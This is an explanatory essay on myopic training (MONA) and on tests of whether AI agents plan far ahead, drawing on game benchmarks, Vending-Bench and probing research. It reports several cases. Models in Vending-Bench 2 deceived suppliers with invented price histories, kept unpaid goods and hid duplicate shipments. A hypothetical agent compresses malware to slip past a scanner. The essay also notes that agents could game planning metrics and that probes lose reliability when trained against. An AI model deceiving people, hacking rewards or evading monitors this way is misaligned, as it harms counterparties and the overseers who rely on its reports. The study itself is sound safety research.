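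The loss in performance will probably be larger for tasks whose results are hard to foresee. An ordinary agent can send an email, get no immediate reward, and learn from the reply whether sending it was a good idea. With MONA, the overseer has to judge the email before anyone replies.

### Does short-sighted training make a short-sighted agent?

The AI researcher Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that short-sighted training doesn't have to produce a short-sighted agent. If approval depends on what an action will lead to, an agent that wants high approval benefits from working out those consequences. It may then make long-term plans even though its training never rewards later results.

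Ngo also showed that short-sighted training has a far-sighted equivalent. For any approval function M, an ordinary agent with the reward

R(s, a) = M(s, a) − γ · max M(s′, a′)

has the same best policy. The maximum is over the actions *a′* available in the next position. For example, if fetching a key has an approval of 0.8, the best action after it has an approval of 0.9, and γ = 0.9, the equivalent reward for fetching the key is 0.8 − 0.81 = −0.01. In this sense, whatever safety MONA has must come from what the overseer approves, since a far-sighted agent could learn the same behavior from a suitable reward. The equivalence assumes that the agent can't tamper with its training.

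Predicting the future can also mislead an overseer. In Ngo's example, an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time, and the overseer rates each paragraph by imagining the finished book. The agent plans a book that contains propaganda for AI. If the overseer imagines the book in enough detail for the propaganda to be persuasive, they rate the first paragraph higher. An overseer who can't imagine that much detail may also give ratings that are too vague to teach the agent to write a good novel.

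Lindner accepts that the best policy under MONA could still include a long-term hack, but argues that training is unlikely to reach such a policy because it improves an agent in small steps, and each set-up step would have to look good to the overseer. The experiments fit this argument, but they involved simple hacks and agents that weren't trying to fool anyone. Ngo's objection is more serious for an agent that already understands its overseer well and has plans of its own.

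### When to use it

Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, which they considered too weak to cause great harm. They recommended first increasing monitoring and fixing the reward whenever a hack appeared. The following year, Desai and colleagues ran well-defended programming tests, and their results suggest that careful checks can still work, at least for the hacks people recognize.

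The researchers expect monitoring to become less reliable as agents improve, especially if developers also train against the monitor. They imagine that an agent assigned to make money starts sending malicious software, and a scanner catches it. If training then penalizes the agent whenever the scanner raises an alarm, the agent may learn to compress the software so that the scanner misses it. With MONA, compressing the file would earn no extra approval, because an overseer would not see how it helps.

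The MONA paper therefore presents the method as most useful where the measured outcome is unreliable and people can't be sure of catching every hack, or where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable. The designer has to decide how much work counts as one step. A step should be small enough that the overseer can evaluate it accurately and the agent can't do serious harm within it. For a programming agent, a single change to a file might qualify, but a whole day's work probably wouldn't. More capable agents may need shorter steps.

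## Testing whether an agent plans for the long run

Some designers want an agent to plan far ahead, and others use methods like MONA to stop it from forming long plans of its own. Both groups need to know how far ahead the agent plans, which they can't reliably judge from its final score.

An agent can win often without planning well for the long run, partly through luck. In an eight-player game, an agent no better than its opponents wins one game in eight on average. Over 20 games, it still has about a 10% chance of winning at least five, the average for an agent that wins twice as often. *Instrumenting Failure* (Kingston, Singh and Blair, 2026) points out that a poor decision in poker still wins some hands. Weak opponents cause a similar problem, because an agent that always takes the nearest gain may beat them too. An agent can also do well for the wrong reason, like the planners that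 scored well in Flower because they were slow to reach the flowers. Replaying positions can test an agent's judgment, but not whether the agent acts on it.

Researchers have built long tasks in which early investment matters and recorded what agents do in them. They have also removed a later reward to see whether agents stop preparing for it, and looked for plans inside the agents' neural networks.

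### Investing early in a trading game

Feng, Chen and He (2026), in *SidConArena*, had language models play a version of the board game Sidereal Confluence. Each turn, players negotiate binding trades, use converters to turn some resources into others, and bid in a sealed auction for colonies and technologies. Only the value of a player's holdings at the end counts. Before then, a player can estimate its position as

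U = value of resources held + expected output of its converters until the end

Buying a productive asset lowers short-term reward and improves long-run position. Suppose a technology costs 6 and produces resources worth 2 a turn. With five turns left it returns 10, a profit of 4, but with two turns left it returns only 4, a loss of 2. A good player buys such assets early and stops when too few turns remain to recover the price.

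The researchers ran games in which one model played every seat, and a 20-game tournament between different models. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash did best in the single-model games, and GPT-4o mini did much worse. None of these three is still a leading model.

The agents followed the rules and usually made moves that looked reasonable at the time. In one game, an agent saved its resources and kept a balanced stock, but it failed to buy productive assets early and had little to convert into points at the end. This is what short-sighted play would look like, but Feng and colleagues chose the game as a typical case and don't count how often the pattern occurred.

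Some of the other mistakes they list may not be mistakes. GPT-4o mini traded goods with a listed value of 3 for one ship with a listed value of 1. But ships are the currency of the auction, and the listed value leaves out what a ship can win there, so an agent planning to bid on a good technology might be right to make that trade. DeepSeek-V3.2 sold a ship for goods listed at 2 and described the trade as excellent value, which is correct by the listed values. A test that scores trades by listed values can therefore penalize an agent for planning ahead.

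The overall results also have weaknesses. When one model plays every seat, one copy gains whatever another loses in a bad trade, so the average result is a poor measure of how well the model bargains. In a tournament, agents that recognized each other could raise their ratings by offering each other generous trades.

### A running estimate in Civilization V

In 2026, two groups released tests called CivBench, each based on a different Civilization game. *CivBench* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses Civilization V, where eight players compete over hundreds of turns to win by conquest, science, culture or diplomacy. The language model decides which victory to pursue, what to research and how much weight to give to priorities such as expansion or attack, and the game's built-in AI moves the units.

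Each game has only one winner, so the result provides little information for the amount of play. The researchers therefore trained a neural network on 551 games to estimate every player's chance of winning on every turn, from features such as technologies, cities and military strength. Given one position from an eventual winner and one from a player who didn't win, the network rates the winner's chance higher 86.5% of the time. The in-game score ranks the winner higher 82.5% of the time, but it is accurate only for wins by conquest.

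A player's result for the game is an average of these estimates, with more weight on later turns. For example, if we made estimates only at 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the game, we could use those percentages as the weights.

| Player | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late winner | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.415 |
| Early leader | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.420 |

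The early leader has the better average despite losing. In 146 of the 551 games, the winner did not have the best standing, so Chen and colleagues adjusted the results to rank the winner first. A player whose slow plan narrowly failed gets no such adjustment, so the measure may still undervalue patient play.

Seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, played 307 of the games. None consistently beat the built-in AI's strategy module, which has a rating of 1500. Some agents received a full report on the game each turn, while others received briefings from a weaker model, and this difference could matter as much as the choice of model.

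| Model | Rating with full report | Rating with briefings |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 1436 | 1503 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 1421 | 1496 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1497 | 1398 |

For comparison, the researchers also tested a player that picked technologies and policies at random and left its other settings alone. Its rating was 1339, so on the usual Elo scale it would do better than the full built-in AI about 28% of the time. A player can evidently do fairly well without any strategy when the built-in AI handles its units and cities.

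The game records are more informative about planning than the ratings. Most models changed the type of victory they were pursuing two to six times a game, compared with about 20 times for the built-in AI. They usually changed when their estimated chance of winning was already well below one in eight. They may have responded to trouble too late, or they may have sensibly kept to a plan until it failed. Chen and colleagues leave the question open and suggest giving different agents the same saved game to compare their responses.

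Using the estimated chance of winning as a training reward would be risky. In a simpler version of the estimator, a larger share of the world's science output slightly lowers a player's estimated chance, because that share overlaps with other features such as technologies. This does little harm in a forecast, but an agent trained to raise the estimate could increase its reward, at least for a while, by cutting its research.

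### Stated plans in Civilization VI

In the other benchmark, *CivBench* (Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026), the language model plays Civilization VI without a built-in AI to carry out its strategy. A game can last more than 300 turns and require thousands of calls to the 76 available tools. Each game costs between $31 and $229. The agent sees only what it requests, so it has to call a tool to find out whether a rival is close to winning.

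Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 played a total of 23 games and won three. This sample is far too small to rank the models, and final scores varied about as much between games by the same model as between models. Andrews and colleagues instead examined whether the agents followed their stated plans.

Their instructions told the agents to keep a diary with concrete plans for the next five to ten turns, such as founding a second city. A language model then checked which plans the agents carried out, and the researchers calculated

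follow-through = (plans carried out + ½ · plans partly carried out) / all plans

Follow-through is the share of its plans that an agent completes, with each partly completed plan counting as half. Within ten turns, the three models with enough data scored between 48.2% and 65.8%. Across all the agents, follow-through rose from 40.8% after five turns to 57.7% after ten and 63.4% after 20, so most of the plans unfinished after ten turns were still unfinished after 20.

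The agents also paid little attention to their rivals, though they couldn't plan around threats they hadn't seen. The instructions advised checking everyone's progress towards victory every 20 turns, but the agents did so only every 30 to 75. In all 20 defeats, a check would have revealed the threat at least 20 turns before the end, and in eight of them the agent didn't check during those last 20 turns. Andrews and colleagues acknowledge that checking might not have saved those games.

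Low follow-through is harder to interpret. An agent that forgets what it prepared for wastes the preparation, but dropping a plan is sometimes the right response to new information, and the measure doesn't distinguish between the two. An agent could also easily game the measure, scoring 100% by writing down only what it was certain to finish, such as a building already under construction. Similarly, it could increase its share of monitoring calls by making them and ignoring the answers.

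### A year with a vending machine

Some long tasks mainly test whether an agent can keep going. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), models ran a simulated vending machine, ordering stock, setting prices and paying daily fees. Each step was simple, but a run used more than 20 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that failed because it misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or got stuck in a loop of irrelevant messages. These failures weren't clearly related to when the model's context window filled up, so running out of memory doesn't seem to explain them.

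The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, lasts one simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and refund requests. The agent starts with $500, and its score is its final bank balance. These were the eight highest average scores in late September 2026, each from five or six runs.

| Model | Final balance |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
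| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 |
| Grok 4.6 | $9,047 |

Several of these averages are uncertain by more than $1,000, so the order in the middle of the table means little. GPT-6 Sol also won three of four games against Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5 in which all three ran machines at the same location.

According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy could earn about $63,000, four times as much as GPT-6 Astra. No person played to produce this figure, but it suggests that the models miss large opportunities. The test is weaker evidence of whether they can sacrifice short-term reward for long-term gain. Stock bought today probably sells within weeks, so an agent can do well by repeating a sensible routine.

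The bank balance is also a proxy for running a business well. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), all three models deceived suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 made up price histories and misrepresented agreed terms, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. The score counts money gained this way the same as honest profit, though a real business would risk losing its suppliers or ending up in court. The score also ignores unsold stock, so an agent does best by letting the machine run empty as the year ends, even though an owner who planned to stay open would need to restock.

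### Taking away the pay-off

A more direct way to find out whether an agent does one thing for the sake of another is to remove the second and see whether it still does the first. Hüyük and Doshi-Velez turn this into a number, the *strategic link score*:

link score = π(a | s) − π_blocked(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the agent makes the set-up decision, and π_blocked(a | s) is that probability when the agent knows, while planning, that the pay-off decision is unavailable. If an agent fetches a key 90% of the time, but only 30% of the time when it knows the key's door is blocked, the score is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6.

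In their two-step example, the agent behaves the same under both sets of rewards. The score is 1 − 0 = 1 when only the later reward justifies the move, and 1 − 1 = 0 when the move is worthwhile without it.

For the maze with the key, Hüyük and Doshi-Velez took the agent's most likely route and calculated the score for every pair of decisions along it. The first two moves, which went towards the key, were strongly linked to the ninth, which went through the door. Blocking an unrelated move didn't stop the agent from fetching the key.

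The method estimates how far ahead an agent plans from the time between its strongly linked decisions. It requires someone to block the agent's options and let it plan again, but it doesn't require access to the agent's rewards or discount factor. The researchers used it on a traffic simulator, closing roads to see how far ahead the drivers, taken together, were effectively planning their routes.

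Link scores can also make advice safer, because someone who follows only the first half of a linked recommendation may end up worse off than before, like an agent that fetches the key but never opens the door. A 2026 version of the paper, by Hüyük, Doshi-Velez and two other coauthors, adds a chess example and simulations of healthcare and crisis negotiation.

An agent can score zero and still be preparing for something. If the key opens two equally good shortcuts, blocking either one leaves the key just as useful, so both scores are zero even though the agent fetches the key only to use a shortcut. The tester would have to block both together. A trained network may also fail to replan when its options change. It may still fetch the key out of habit when the door is blocked, even though it learned the habit because of the door. The tester then has to retrain it with the door blocked, which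 takes a lot of compute for a large model.

A high score doesn't prove that an agent sacrificed short-term reward. Suppose both first moves earn 1 point, but only one leads to a later reward. Blocking the later reward makes the moves equally good, so an agent that breaks ties at random goes from choosing the move that led to it 100% of the time to 50%. That drop gives a score of 0.5, even though the agent never gave up any short-term reward.

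The same idea might help detect multi-step reward hacking. In Camera Dropbox, a tester could make it impossible to push in a second box. An agent that blocks the camera only to get that box in should then stop blocking it, if it can replan. But an agent that understood the test could hide the connection by spending a few extra steps to block the camera anyway. And if training rewarded high link scores, an agent could earn them by making its early moves depend on later options for no good reason, because the score is based only on probabilities, not on whether the plan works.

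### Looking for plans inside the network

What an agent says it is thinking may have little to do with what it does, so asking it is easier but may not be a reliable test. Kingston and colleagues had three small open models play five simple games with hidden information, such as tiny versions of poker. At each decision, they separately asked the model what it believed about the opponent's hidden cards or pieces. The models' actions were a best response to that stated belief 39% to 53% of the time, compared with 36% to 38% by chance. The questions about belief and action described the opponent differently, which may account for some of the mismatch, and larger models may be more consistent.

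Researchers can look for plans in an agent's network instead of relying on the agent's own account. In 2019, Raiman and colleagues trained a separate model, often called a *probe*, to predict OpenAI Five's later objectives from its internal state. They found signs of some objectives minutes before the program carried them out. This is better evidence of planning than the program's long effective horizon, which describes only what training rewarded.

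A probe's ability to predict an agent's actions doesn't by itself establish that the network has a plan. A team that is far ahead and standing next to an enemy tower will probably destroy it soon, and a spectator could predict that without knowing the team's intentions. The probe may be relying on the same clues. A stronger test is to change the suspected plan inside the network and check whether the agent's behavior changes with it.

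In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Thomas Bush and colleagues tested whether an agent plans ahead in Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets and a single bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent had learned to play without a built-in model of the game or a search procedure. The researchers could still read from its internal state which way it would later push the boxes, and when they altered that state, the agent's route changed. The agent also solved more puzzles when it had extra time to compute before moving, as we would expect if it was using the time to plan.

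Language models plan ahead too, at least over short distances. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku chose possible rhymes for a line of verse before it started writing the line. When they suppressed the planned word, the model wrote a line with a different ending. But a line of verse is only a few words long, so this isn't evidence of plans that last for hundreds of turns.

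Changing the internal state doesn't always have such a clear effect. Kingston and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Sobotka and colleagues in which probes could recover hidden facts about a game from a model's internal state, but altering those parts of the state only partly changed the model's actions. The model apparently made limited use of this information or also stored it elsewhere.

Like other monitors, probes can also become less reliable if developers train against them, because the agent may learn to represent a long-term plan in a way the probes miss. Developers could keep some probes out of training, much as SpecBench keeps some of its tests hidden from the agent. This would help only if they didn't also use the hidden probes to choose which version of the agent to keep.
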